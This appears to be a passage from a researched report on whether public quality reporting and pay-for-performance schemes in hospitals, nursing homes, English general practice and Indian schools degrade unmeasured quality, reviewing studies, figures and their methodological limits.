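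Outcomes nevertheless got worse for people who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks rose by almost half a percentage point. The effect on their death rate was significant under one assumption about when the report cards took effect but not under another. These patients were about as likely as before to have bypass surgery eventually, so outright refusals to operate cannot fully explain the worse outcomes. But fewer of them had angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon, and early treatment became less common. Healthier patients benefited slightly. Hospital spending rose for both groups, and Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

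Peterson and colleagues had found no loss of access. The share of older New Yorkers who left the state for bypass surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and bypass surgery after a heart attack became more common. This addresses the fear that surgeons would operate less overall, but Dranove and colleagues also found more operations. Their objection is about which patients had them, and there the two studies conflict. Peterson and colleagues, like Hannan and colleagues, report that New York's bypass patients were becoming riskier. Clinical risk factors describe a patient's condition better than past hospital use does, but hospitals had no reason to distort records of past use.

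Dranove and colleagues' design is stronger for judging the omitted quality, because it counts patients whether or not they had surgery. Its main weakness is that only two states had report cards, so any other change in heart care there in the early 1990s could look like an effect of publication. The results held up fairly well when Dranove and colleagues used only three neighbouring states for comparison.

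Later reviews report similarly mixed results. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* (Roland and Dudley, 2015) cites evidence that New York surgeons became more reluctant to operate on Black and Hispanic patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) finds modest improvements in some outcomes alongside avoidance of high-risk cases, though it does not formally grade the studies it reviews.

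### Hospital reports in Wisconsin and Japan

New York's patients apparently made little use of the ratings. According to the Commonwealth Fund, a US health care foundation, Ashish Jha's analysis of 31 hospitals between 1989 and 2002 found that patients could greatly reduce their risk of dying by choosing a top performer. Jha saw no real evidence that they did so. Surgeons with poor results were more likely to leave the profession, which can raise average quality even if neither patients nor the remaining surgeons change their behavior. However, Dranove and colleagues cite earlier work in which highly rated doctors and hospitals gained market share, so patient choice may have played some part.

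An experiment in Wisconsin separated the effects of publishing hospitals' performance from the effects of reporting it to them privately. In 2001 an alliance of employers published ratings of 24 hospitals in the south of the state and distributed them widely, including in the Madison newspaper. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own performance or no report. They followed the hospitals for two years using state discharge records.

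The clearest differences were in obstetric care. Eight hospitals in the public group started with more complications than expected, and two years later only one still had more than expected. About two-thirds of the 15 poor performers that received private reports remained below standard, as did nearly as many of the 12 that received none. Hospitals in the public group that improved had reported an average of 5.7 activities to reduce obstetric complications, compared with 2.6 among those that did not change.

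A second analysis, which took account of hospital size, found that private reports worked as well as public ones. The public group again did best when Hibbard and colleagues left out one large hospital that had got worse, but a result that depends on removing one hospital is fragile. The employers also chose the hospitals in the public group by location, not at random. The other hospitals were randomly assigned to receive a private report or none, and those with private reports did better in the second analysis, so feedback alone may explain part of the improvement.

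Publication did not change where people went for care. This is weak evidence about patient choice, because the data covered only 2,234 hospital stays and most doctors in the area worked with a single hospital. But people who had seen the report remembered which hospitals did well and badly, and hospital managers had expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share. Concern for reputation is therefore the most likely reason for any extra effect of publication.

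Hibbard and colleagues measured the same kinds of complications that the report had rated. Their results therefore show that hospitals can improve a published measure by changing care, but not what happened to aspects of care that the report didn't rate.

Even the published outcomes do not always improve. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care* (Yamana, Kodan and colleagues, 2018) examines a Japanese government project in which groups of hospitals published quality indicators. The researchers matched 135 participating hospitals with 135 similar ones and examined 30,220 heart attack patients. In both groups, 13.2% died in hospital. For each year after a hospital joined, the odds of death changed by a factor of 0.98 relative to the comparison hospitals, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.22. The study therefore found no clinical gain, but the interval is wide enough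 to include a substantial yearly improvement or worsening.

Yamana and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in which publishing quality indicators did not significantly improve care for heart attacks or heart failure. Results for whole regions also differ. *Mandatory public reporting of coronary artery bypass grafting* (Medical Xpress, 2018) associates Massachusetts' mandatory reports with better bypass outcomes than the national average. *Public reporting has not improved German hospital quality, finds study* (Medical Xpress, 2023) describes a national programme without payment for performance.

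### Nursing Home Compare

Nursing homes provide a more direct test of the degradation thesis. In 2002 the US government launched Nursing Home Compare, a website comparing homes on selected measures of care. The standard assessments that homes were already completing for their residents covered much more than the site showed. The unpublished items were omitted qualities in the strict sense, because improving them did not improve a home's published results.

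In *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) used assessments of nursing home residents recovering after a hospital stay to compare care before and after public reporting began. On average, care improved on both the published and the unpublished measures.

However, care not covered by the published measures improved most in homes that scored well on those measures or had improved on them considerably. In low-scoring homes, it stayed the same or got worse. Werner and colleagues warn that publication may therefore widen the gap between good and bad homes.

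The average improvement is evidence against the strong form of the degradation thesis. The low-scoring homes fit the usual argument for the thesis better, since a home with too few nurses may improve a published measure only by neglecting something else. In the better homes, more effective management could have improved both the published measures and the rest of care. But good homes may also have been improving before the site existed, and a comparison over time cannot fully separate the site's effect from other changes in those years.

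Surveys of nursing home managers offer some support for both explanations. Pimentel, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality*, summarize a 2004 survey that 724 managers answered:

| Response to the first published scores | Share of homes |
|---|---|
| Investigated the reasons for their scores | 63% |
| Changed the priorities of existing improvement work | 42% |
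| Started new improvement programmes | 20% |
| Moved staff from other work to care that had scored badly | 9% |
| Changed the types of residents they admitted | 4% |

Only 9% of managers said they had moved staff in the way the degradation thesis predicts. The true share may be higher, because managers have little reason to admit it and about half of those invited did not reply. Homes could also take effort away from unpublished care without moving staff, by changing the priorities of existing work. Homes with poor scores were more likely to act, so indifference probably doesn't explain their lack of progress on unpublished care. In a second survey in 2007, up to 80% of managers said they had made no major investments in response to the scores. If so, the better homes' gains must have come mostly from inexpensive changes or from causes unrelated to the site.

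### Misreported data

Nursing homes fill in the assessments behind many of their own published scores. A home can therefore appear to improve by recording fewer problems. For a problem such as serious falls,

$$\text{published rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{share reported}.$$

If 5% of a nursing home's residents have a serious fall and the home reports 80% of these falls, its published rate is 4%. If 6% of residents later have a serious fall but the home reports only half of these falls, the published rate drops to 3%. Families comparing the two rates would see a 25% improvement even though more residents were having serious falls.

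Underreporting on this scale is realistic. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, matched homes' assessments with hospital records for 2011 to 2017. Homes had reported only 60.0% of the falls with major injury that sent residents to hospital. For severe pressure ulcers, wounds that develop when someone lies or sits in one position too long, the figure was 67.7%. Underreporting was widespread across the 13,179 homes in the study.

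The homes that reported the fewest falls looked safer than they were:

| Average for long-stay residents or their homes | Lowest-reporting homes | Highest-reporting homes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious falls reported | 33.0% | 94.3% |
| Hospital stays for serious falls per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published rate of serious falls | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Star rating for quality measures | 3.69 | 3.52 |
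| Star rating from inspections | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Star rating for staffing | 2.98 | 3.21 |

The two groups had almost the same rate of hospital stays for falls, but the published rate was nearly a third lower in the homes that underreported. Those homes also had better ratings for quality measures and worse ratings from inspectors. Sanghavi and Chen did not compare reporting before and after publication, so some of the unreported falls may be due to carelessness that began long before the website. Steady underreporting makes homes hard to compare, but it doesn't create a false trend unless the reporting changes.

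Pimentel and colleagues report that in late 2017, about 33% of long-stay residents in homes run by the Department of Veterans Affairs were recorded as having moderate to severe pain, compared with under 7% in other US homes. The veterans' homes had not yet begun publishing their ratings. Veterans may have more pain, but part of the gap could come from the other homes recording less of it because their scores were public.

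This problem affects Werner and colleagues' unpublished measures less than the published ones. Homes completed the assessments used for both, but they had no published score to protect on the unpublished measures. A home that became more careful with its paperwork could still have changed how it recorded both kinds.

The safest results to publish are those recorded by someone other than the surgeon or nursing home, such as hospital bills, inspections and deaths. Payroll records are harder to falsify than a home's own account of its staffing. After 2016, the US government added to its nursing home ratings five measures based on insurance claims, which record a hospital stay even if the home does not report it.

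Homes can still influence some of these outcomes by other means. *Does quality disclosure improve quality?*, a paper on nursing home report cards in Germany, cites a 2013 study by Konetzka, Polsky and Werner that describes readmission to hospital as an unintended effect of public reporting. A home that sends a declining resident back to hospital before the next assessment may keep that person out of its published scores, but researchers can find the readmission in the hospital's records. Deaths are even harder to hide, but a home can lower its death rate by admitting healthier people. Researchers would have to follow everyone who needed a place in a home to detect that, as Dranove and colleagues followed everyone who reached hospital with a heart attack.

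## Waiting-time targets and quality bonuses in English health care

Three programmes in England tied money to measures of care, and one also put managers' jobs at risk. The programmes rewarded different aspects of care, so what they left out also differed.

| Programme | Start | What it rewarded | Omitted quality that researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour target | 2004 | Patients leaving the emergency department within four hours | Deaths after the visit |
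| Quality and Outcomes Framework | 2004 | Listed tasks and results in family doctors' practices | Tasks that were not on the list |
| Advancing Quality | 2008 | Mainly steps in the hospital care of six groups of patients | Deaths, including deaths from other conditions |

### Emergency patients who leave just before four hours

From December 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in November 2010. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, regardless of whether patients survived. The fine was more than twice the average payment for treating one of these patients.

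Researchers cannot easily compare hospitals with and without the target, because it applied everywhere at once and nobody had kept systematic records of waits before then. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) instead studied when patients left relative to the four-hour deadline. Across 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, they found a very large spike in departures just before four hours, a pattern economists call bunching. A major US hospital's records show no such spike, so the deadline is the obvious explanation.

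Gruber and colleagues assumed that the four-hour target did not affect patients who left before 180 minutes or after 400 minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers leaving at those times and used it to estimate how many would have left at each time in between without a deadline. By this estimate, the target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range, and by an average of 59 minutes for those who left within four hours only because of it.

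The effect on mortality is harder to estimate, because the patients who left just before four hours are a mixture. Some would have left by then anyway, while others would have stayed longer and may have been sicker to begin with. If a share $\rho$ would have left by then anyway, the death rate to expect in the mixed group is

$$m = \rho\, m_{\text{early}} + (1-\rho)\, m_{\text{late}},$$

where $m_{\text{early}}$ and $m_{\text{late}}$ are the death rates the two kinds of patient would have had without the target. Suppose 60% would have left by then anyway and have a 2% risk of dying within 30 days, while the other 40% have a 4% risk. If the target does nothing for survival, 2.8% of the mixed group will die. If only 2.4% die, the target has prevented one death in seven.

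Mortality within 30 days fell by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, and Gruber and colleagues (2023) report the same percentage. After a year the relative reduction was only 3.1%, mainly because more patients would have died by then anyway. The absolute reduction shrank only slightly.

This result holds only if the patients whom hospitals hurried were similar to those who stayed past four hours. If hospitals hurried the healthier ones, mortality just before the deadline would look low even if care had not improved. Gruber and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in age or arrival by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse recorded medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small, if anything. A typical department also had only three or four patients near the limit at any time, about one per doctor on shift, so staff rarely had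 to choose between them. Still, the recorded traits explain only about 6% of the variation in mortality, and doctors may have acted on signs of illness that the records omit.

### Why shorter waits might save lives

The target shortened waits, but it also raised the share of patients admitted to hospital by 4.6 percentage points. Either change could have saved lives, so Gruber and colleagues looked for groups in which the target had affected one much more than the other.

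Waits and mortality fell more for patients with more severe diagnoses, but their admissions rose no more than those of other patients. When hospital wards were crowded, the target caused fewer extra admissions but reduced waits and mortality by about as much as usual. Both comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, lowered mortality. About half of the time saved came before treatment began, and most of the rest came from shorter treatment in the emergency department, which brought admitted patients to specialists sooner.

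The causes of death also fit this explanation. The target reduced mortality most among patients with blood poisoning, strokes and other blood vessel problems, for which fast treatment matters. It had no significant effect on deaths from cancer, which an hour's delay should rarely change. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a separate study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. This is only an association, and hospitals with long waits may have other problems too.

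### Gaming the four-hour limit

A hospital can also meet a deadline without treating anyone faster. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman looked for both gaming (making performance look better than it is) and effort substitution (putting less effort into whatever the target does not measure). Using data from all 155 hospital trusts, the organizations that run England's public hospitals, they found that waiting times fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of any of the harms critics had predicted.

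Gruber and colleagues found one distortion. A decision to admit a patient stops the clock, and many of the extra admissions seem to have been made mainly for that purpose, since they led to no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital. The government still paid for them, and the cost of these patients' care rose by about 5%. The extra admissions may also have taken beds or staff time from patients already on the wards, whom the mortality estimate does not cover.

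False records seem to have been rare. If staff record times honestly, waits in minutes should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and by this test fewer than 1% of records looked wrong. Almost a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points, although changing a few more recorded times would have spared them the penalty. Some New Zealand hospitals behaved worse under a six-hour target, stopping the clock for patients who were still waiting or moving them to short-stay units that existed only in name. False records alone would not explain the fall in English mortality, because changing a recorded time does not keep a patient alive.

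### Payments to family doctors

In April 2004 the UK began paying family doctors according to their scores on 146 indicators, 76 of them clinical. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, determined up to 25% of a practice's income. Its designers included many indicators partly to stop doctors from concentrating on a few tasks.

Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, examined what happened to tasks that earned no bonus. They followed 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded activities in the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. Some activities were measurements, such as checking blood pressure, and others concerned prescribing. For each activity, they projected the trend from April 2000 to March 2003 and compared it with what doctors later did. They excluded patients for whom an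 otherwise unrewarded task earned money because of another illness.

| Type of activity | Difference from trend, first year | Difference from trend, third year |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement | +14.5 points | +3.9 points |
| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded measurement | +0.3 (−0.8 to 1.3) | −5.6 (−6.6 to −4.6) |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 (−1.9 to 0.2) | −1.7 (−2.7 to 0.0) |

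After one year, the scheme seemed not to have harmed unrewarded care, but after three years, seven of the nine unrewarded measurement tasks were significantly below trend.

Most of this care was still improving. For example, the share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood glucose test on record rose from 25% to 46% in the two years before the projection begins. It reached 78% by the scheme's third year, but would have reached 91% if the earlier trend had continued. Doran and colleagues count the difference as a shortfall, although many more patients had been tested than before the scheme.

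A slowdown of this kind is hard to see at first because the gap grows gradually. If performance on a task had been rising by 5 points a year and neglect slows the rise to 3, it is 2 points below trend after one year and 6 points below after three. Audits and new computer systems were improving care before the payments began, and they could have delayed the slowdown for a while after doctors turned their attention away from unrewarded tasks.

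The shortfall might also have arisen without neglect. No rate can exceed 100%, so one that rises 10 points a year must eventually slow. Doran and colleagues used a statistical scale that reduces this problem, and their method predicted rates in the last year before the scheme fairly well from the previous two years. However, five of the 17 *rewarded* measurement tasks were also significantly below trend by the third year. Doctors had no reason to neglect those tasks, so some of the projections were probably too high. The payments started across the whole country at once, so there were no unaffected practices for comparison.

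Other evidence suggests that the scheme improved some unrewarded work for the patients it covered. Healthcare Economist (2010), a health policy blog, describes a study by Matt Sutton and colleagues that found no obvious diversion of effort and a 10.9-percentage-point increase in unrewarded record-keeping for these patients. The blog suggests that doctors may have expected the government to reward those records later, and that unrecorded care could still have declined.

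Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. Tasks that were never rewarded showed a median change of zero after one year and −1.9 points after three. These figures come from the same 19 activities that Doran and colleagues had studied, so they do not independently confirm the decline. Ho and colleagues also reported some outcomes that the earlier study lacked. Patients reported slightly worse continuity of care, and deaths from the conditions the scheme covered did not fall faster than expected from trends in other countries.

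Some of the rewarded gains may not be real either. The review cites evidence that blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of year, and clustered at the level required for payment.

### Advancing Quality

The Advancing Quality scheme began in October 2008 at all 24 eligible hospital trusts in north-west England. It scored their care for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacements. Most measures covered steps in care, but the scheme also scored mortality among heart attack patients. In the first year, the top quarter of hospitals received a bonus of 4% of their income from treating these groups of patients, and the next quarter received 2%.

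*Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues, 2012) compared changes in mortality in the north-west with changes in the rest of England, for the three emergency conditions with bonuses and six without. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that mortality for the rewarded conditions fell by 1.3 percentage points over 18 months, equivalent to 890 fewer deaths. There was no such fall for the other six.

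Pneumonia mortality showed the clearest improvement, falling by 1.6 points. Heart attack mortality, which the scheme scored directly, did not fall significantly. The early gain therefore does not seem to have come simply from hospitals trying to lower a published death rate.

Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues (2014), in *Long-Term Effect of Hospital Pay for Performance on Mortality in England*, found that the reduction in mortality had not been sustained at 42 months. *Evaluation of the Advancing Quality pay-for-performance programme* reports that mortality from the rewarded conditions was falling in the rest of England too. The north-west could therefore lose its advantage without its own results getting worse. Kristensen and colleagues studied more than 1.8 million admissions for eight conditions, five of which carried no bonuses. In the longer term, mortality in the north-west fell significantly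 for two of those five, alcoholic liver disease and acute kidney failure.

### When the scheme affects the comparison group

Roland and Dudley suggest that the later results may reflect a positive spillover, in which better habits spread to the care of patients whose treatment earned no bonus. But they could also mean that the scheme had no lasting effect and that hospitals in the north-west were improving for some other reason. McDonald, Boaden and colleagues call the findings at 42 months "open to interpretation" in *A qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the Advancing Quality pay-for-performance programme*.

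A little algebra shows why the data cannot settle this. Let $r$ be the scheme's effect on mortality from the rewarded conditions and $u$ its effect on the unrewarded ones. Let $c$ be any change in the north-west, relative to other regions, that would have happened without the scheme. Comparing the rewarded conditions across regions gives $r + c$, which mixes the scheme's effect with the regional change. Researchers can remove the regional change by subtracting the result for unrewarded conditions:

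$$(r + c) - (u + c) = r - u.$$

This gives the right answer only if $u$ is zero. Suppose mortality falls by one point for both groups of conditions. If the scheme caused both falls, $r$ and $u$ are both −1. If the scheme did nothing and the whole region was improving, $r$ and $u$ are both zero and $c$ is −1. The subtraction gives zero either way, so the scheme appears to have had no effect even if it lowered mortality in both groups.

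The error can also make a scheme look better than it is. Compared only with other regions, mortality from the rewarded conditions fell by 0.9 percentage points in the first 18 months, while mortality from the unrewarded conditions rose by 0.4 points, though not significantly. The larger published reduction of 1.3 points apparently comes from subtracting the second change from the first. If hospitals had caused the rise by moving staff to patients whose care earned bonuses, this calculation would have counted harm to other patients as a benefit of the scheme.

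The early gain is also less certain than it first seemed. In *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies*, Kreif, Grieve and colleagues (2015) noted that mortality in the north-west might not have followed the same trend as in the rest of England before the scheme. So they gave more weight to hospitals elsewhere where mortality had previously followed a similar path.

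| Comparison | Rewarded conditions | Unrewarded conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All other regions | −0.88 points (significant) | +0.39 (not significant) |
| Weighted hospitals | −0.45 (not significant) | +0.90 (significant) |

The weighted comparison fits the degradation thesis much better, but it had only six quarters of earlier data to match. Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* that the method can give spurious results when the earlier period is that short.

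Britteon and colleagues found a better way to look for spillovers. If doctors learn from treating patients whose care earns bonuses, their other patients should benefit more when the doctor has treated more of these bonus-eligible patients. A general improvement in the region would not necessarily follow that pattern. The researchers linked patients treated for 50 unrewarded emergency conditions between October 2007 and September 2011 to their doctors, and again compared the region with the rest of England.

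Among patients whose doctors had no contact with the scheme, mortality rose by 0.32 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.10 to 0.54). For each extra bonus patient a doctor treated per quarter, mortality among that doctor's other patients fell by 0.008 points. If these two effects add up, a doctor would need to treat about 40 bonus patients a quarter for the fall to offset the rise. Britteon and colleagues conclude that hospitals diverted resources away from unrewarded patients, while doctors learned things that helped those patients. They also think hospitals sent some unrewarded patients to different doctors, which could explain part of the pattern.

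Overall, mortality from unrewarded conditions rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. In a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *P4P Quality* (2025), Britteon and colleagues estimate that this small rise affected enough patients to offset the earlier gains among patients whose conditions earned bonuses. Their data stop in September 2011 because other regions were starting to adopt similar incentives. The 42-month follow-up continued past that date, so some of its comparison hospitals may have been responding to their own bonuses by the end.

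### How long the effects lasted

The four-hour target was still shortening waits and apparently saving lives more than six years after it began. Gruber and colleagues found this by comparing patients from that period on either side of the deadline, so they did not have to project an old trend. But their estimate holds staff numbers and computer systems fixed, so it leaves out the lasting changes hospitals made when the target began. It also cannot show whether the benefit had grown or shrunk since 2004.

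Under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, even the rewarded care lost most of its early gain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the median gain above trend fell from 6.1 points after one year to 0.7 after three. In Advancing Quality, the fall in mortality had disappeared by 42 months.

Part of the reason may be that pressure eased in both bonus schemes. Most family practices passed the maximum payment threshold for most indicators in the first year, and further improvement on those indicators earned them nothing. Advancing Quality stopped making hospitals compete for bonuses after its first year. From April 2010 it withheld some income until a hospital reached a standard based on first-year scores. The total money at stake stayed the same, but competition had emerged in staff interviews as a key reason for the early changes. By contrast, hospitals could still be fined in 2011/12 for missing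 the four-hour limit, however well they had done before.

The clearest evidence on persistence comes from the period after payments to family doctors stopped. A review by Ho and colleagues found that recorded performance on 31 indicators was a median of 10.7 points below the expected level after one year and 12.8 points below after three. Performance had been steady beforehand, so these estimates depend much less on projecting a rising trend. Some of the fall probably occurred because doctors stopped recording care that they still gave. The review has no matching figures for tasks that were never rewarded, so it does not show whether doctors returned to them after the payments ended.

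## Paying teachers for test scores in Andhra Pradesh

In Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India, a lottery decided which schools could earn bonuses for their teachers. The other schools therefore provide a direct comparison, which was not available for England's payments to family doctors. The bonuses depended only on mathematics and language scores, but the researchers also tested students in science and social studies.

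### How the trial worked

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) describes an experiment that began in 2005 in government-run rural primary schools. A typical school had about three teachers, and each usually taught every subject to a grade. A lottery gave 100 schools individual bonuses, based on the progress of each teacher's own pupils. Another 100 schools had group bonuses, which were based on the school's average progress and were the same for every teacher in the school. A further 100 schools had no bonuses.

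The bonus in rupees was

$$\text{bonus} = 500 \times (\text{gain} - 5),$$

where the gain is the rise in the average score in percentage points. Gains of 5 points or less earned nothing. If a class improved from 25% to 37%, its teacher received 3,500 rupees, a little under half a month's salary. The 5-point threshold allowed for what pupils had forgotten over the summer before the first test, and it did not apply in the second year. The average bonus was about 3% of annual pay.

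Several features made the scheme hard to game. Every pupil counted towards the average, so teachers could not profit by concentrating on children near a pass mark. A pupil who missed the final test lowered the bonus. Outside teams ran the tests, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally. They found two cases of cheating in the second year, and the researchers excluded both cases.

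### Gains in rewarded and unrewarded subjects

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead in all four subjects. The published standard errors imply the intervals below.

| Subject | Did it earn a bonus? | Gain after two years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.27 SD | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Language (Telugu) | Yes | 0.17 SD | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Science | No | 0.11 SD | 0.03 to 0.20 |
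| Social studies | No | 0.18 SD | 0.08 to 0.28 |

Because a lottery assigned the bonuses, the gains in science and social studies can be attributed to them and are a benign spillover in the full sense. Preparation for the unrewarded tests is unlikely to explain the gains. In the first year, schools heard about these tests only a week beforehand and knew they were for research, yet the bonus schools were already ahead by 0.11 SD in science and 0.14 SD in social studies.

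Whatever their starting score, pupils gained an average of at least 0.1 SD in the rewarded subjects. But scores became more spread out, apparently because some teachers responded to the bonuses much more than others. Anyone who values equal results could count equality as an omitted quality that got worse.

### Separating learning from coaching

A teacher can raise scores by drilling pupils on the exact kind of question on the test. To detect this, the researchers had a testing firm include both "mechanical" questions, which followed the format of textbook exercises, and "conceptual" ones, which tested the same skill in an unfamiliar way.

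*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman 2009), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example from the fourth-grade mathematics test. The mechanical question was 34 × 5, and 43% of children got it right. The conceptual question asked for the missing number in 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 8 × □. Answering it only requires counting the eights, but just 8% got it right. A child who has memorized the procedure for multiplying can solve the first problem without knowing that multiplication is repeated addition.

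The gains on the two kinds of question were almost identical. If teachers had only drilled textbook exercises, scores should have risen mainly on the mechanical questions. After two years, pupils in bonus schools were also ahead by 3.9 percentage points on questions that had never appeared in an earlier test and by 4.3 points on repeated ones.

Skill at taking tests may still account for part of the gain. In the second year, the bonus schools led by 4.2 points on multiple-choice language questions and 2.7 points on other language questions, a statistically significant difference. In mathematics, their lead was no larger on multiple-choice questions than on others. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also acknowledge that test-taking skill could carry over to science and social studies.

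### What teachers did differently

Observers who visited without warning found no improvement in attendance. Teachers were absent 25% of the time in bonus schools and 23% in comparison schools. The observers found 42% of teachers actively teaching in the bonus schools and 43% in the others, and they saw no difference in classroom methods. Teachers' own accounts differed much more:

| What teachers reported | Bonus schools | Comparison schools |
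|---|---|---|
| Any special preparation for the final tests | 64% | 32% |
| Extra classwork | 47% | 23% |
| Extra homework | 42% | 20% |
| Practice tests | 30% | 14% |
| Special attention to weaker children | 20% | 7% |
| Classes outside school hours | 16% | 5% |

Muralidharan and Sundararaman conclude that the bonuses did not make teachers attend more often but probably made them work harder when present. The observers could have missed the extra effort, because they visited between September and February and the tests were in March and April. They also recorded whether an activity took place, not how well or how intensively the teacher did it.

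The conclusion therefore depends largely on interviews, and teachers may exaggerate. In a similar trial in Kenya, 75% of teachers said they had assigned more homework, but pupils reported no increase (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010, *Teacher Incentives*). The Indian interviews deserve somewhat more trust because interviewers asked the same open questions in both groups of schools before anyone knew the results, and pupils whose teachers reported extra classes made more progress.

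### Why science could improve without a reward

Teachers with unused time can teach more mathematics without teaching less science. A teacher who spends only two hours of a five-hour school day teaching can add an hour of mathematics and leave the science lessons as they were, but one who already teaches for all five hours would have to cut something else. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom identified this danger in paying for only some of a worker's tasks. In these schools, fewer than half the teachers were teaching when an observer arrived, so there was plenty of unused time.

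Spare time explains why science scores need not fall, but something else must have raised them. One likely reason is that students were reading better. Nearly 60% of rural Indian children aged 6 to 14 could not read at second-grade level, and a child who cannot read a science textbook or exam question will do badly in science even if the lessons are good.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman tested this by measuring how far each pupil's mathematics and language scores exceeded what earlier scores and background predicted. After two years, an extra 1 SD in language went with about 0.40 SD more in science, and an extra 1 SD in mathematics with about 0.23 SD more. Applying these figures to the average gains in the bonus schools gives a rough prediction for science:

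$$0.40 \times 0.17 + 0.23 \times 0.27 \approx 0.13 \text{ SD}.$$

The measured gain was 0.11 SD. A unit of progress in language predicted a larger gain than a unit of progress in mathematics, but mathematics improved more, so in this calculation each subject accounts for about half of the predicted gain.

Once the researchers controlled for progress in mathematics and language, the bonus schools had no remaining advantage in social studies and were 0.05 SD behind in science, a borderline result. Teachers may therefore have moved a little effort away from science, while better reading and arithmetic more than made up for it. But progress in reading and arithmetic was not randomly assigned. If a more energetic teacher taught every subject better, pupils' scores would also rise together, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the improvement in science to reading and arithmetic.

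### Five years of bonuses

The trial initially had funding for two years but ran longer. After the third year, a second lottery selected 50 of the 100 schools in each bonus group to keep the bonuses. In the working draft *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan (2011) followed the one cohort that spent all five years of primary school under the scheme. Implied 95% intervals are in brackets.

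| Subject | Individual bonuses | Group bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.54 SD (0.29 to 0.79) | 0.12 SD (−0.09 to 0.33) |
| Language | 0.35 SD (0.18 to 0.52) | 0.14 SD (−0.02 to 0.30) |
| Science (no bonus) | 0.52 SD (0.28 to 0.77) | 0.16 SD (−0.04 to 0.35) |
| Social studies (no bonus) | 0.30 SD (0.08 to 0.52) | 0.09 SD (−0.10 to 0.27) |

When teachers received individual bonuses, their pupils improved about as much in the unrewarded subjects as in the rewarded ones. Pupils in these schools were also ahead in both unrewarded subjects after every shorter period that Muralidharan examined. By contrast, the unrewarded work of English family doctors had fallen behind its earlier trend by the third year.

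The direction of the five-year effects is more certain than their size. The estimates come from a single cohort, and more than half of the pupils who started were missing from the final tests. Losses were similar in all three groups, so they probably did not cause the difference between the groups, but the pupils who were tested may not represent the whole cohort. Nearly 70% of teachers also transferred in the fifth year. Muralidharan thinks the estimates may be too low because most of the teachers that year were new to the scheme.

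Group bonuses worked about as well as individual ones in the first year but fell behind later. After that year, schools with group bonuses did not do detectably better than the comparison schools on new questions, and their few significant gains were on repeated questions. This looks more like coaching, although the differences between question types were small. Muralidharan suggests that even in a school with three teachers, it may be difficult for them to judge how hard their colleagues are working.

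### What duration says about stronger incentives

The trial lasted five years, long enough for teachers to discover shortcuts. If they could easily have earned more by drilling students or neglecting science, they could have learned this by the third or fourth year, but there is no sign of it in the science scores. The result also makes it unlikely that the early gains came only from the scheme's novelty.

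But teachers faced roughly the same reward in each of those five years, even as pupils spent more years being taught under the bonuses. Muralidharan changed the formula in the third year to set fairer targets, without intending to change the expected payment.

The comparison of individual and group bonuses gives some evidence that, within the range tested, stronger incentives went with larger gains in unrewarded subjects. Suppose a school has three classes of equal size and one teacher raises her own class's average by 3 points above the threshold. She earns an extra 1,500 rupees under an individual bonus, but only 500 under a group bonus because the school average rises by just 1 point. The individual bonus therefore rewards her own effort three times as strongly. After two years, scores in science, an unrewarded subject, were up 0.19 SD under individual bonuses and 0.04 SD under group bonuses.

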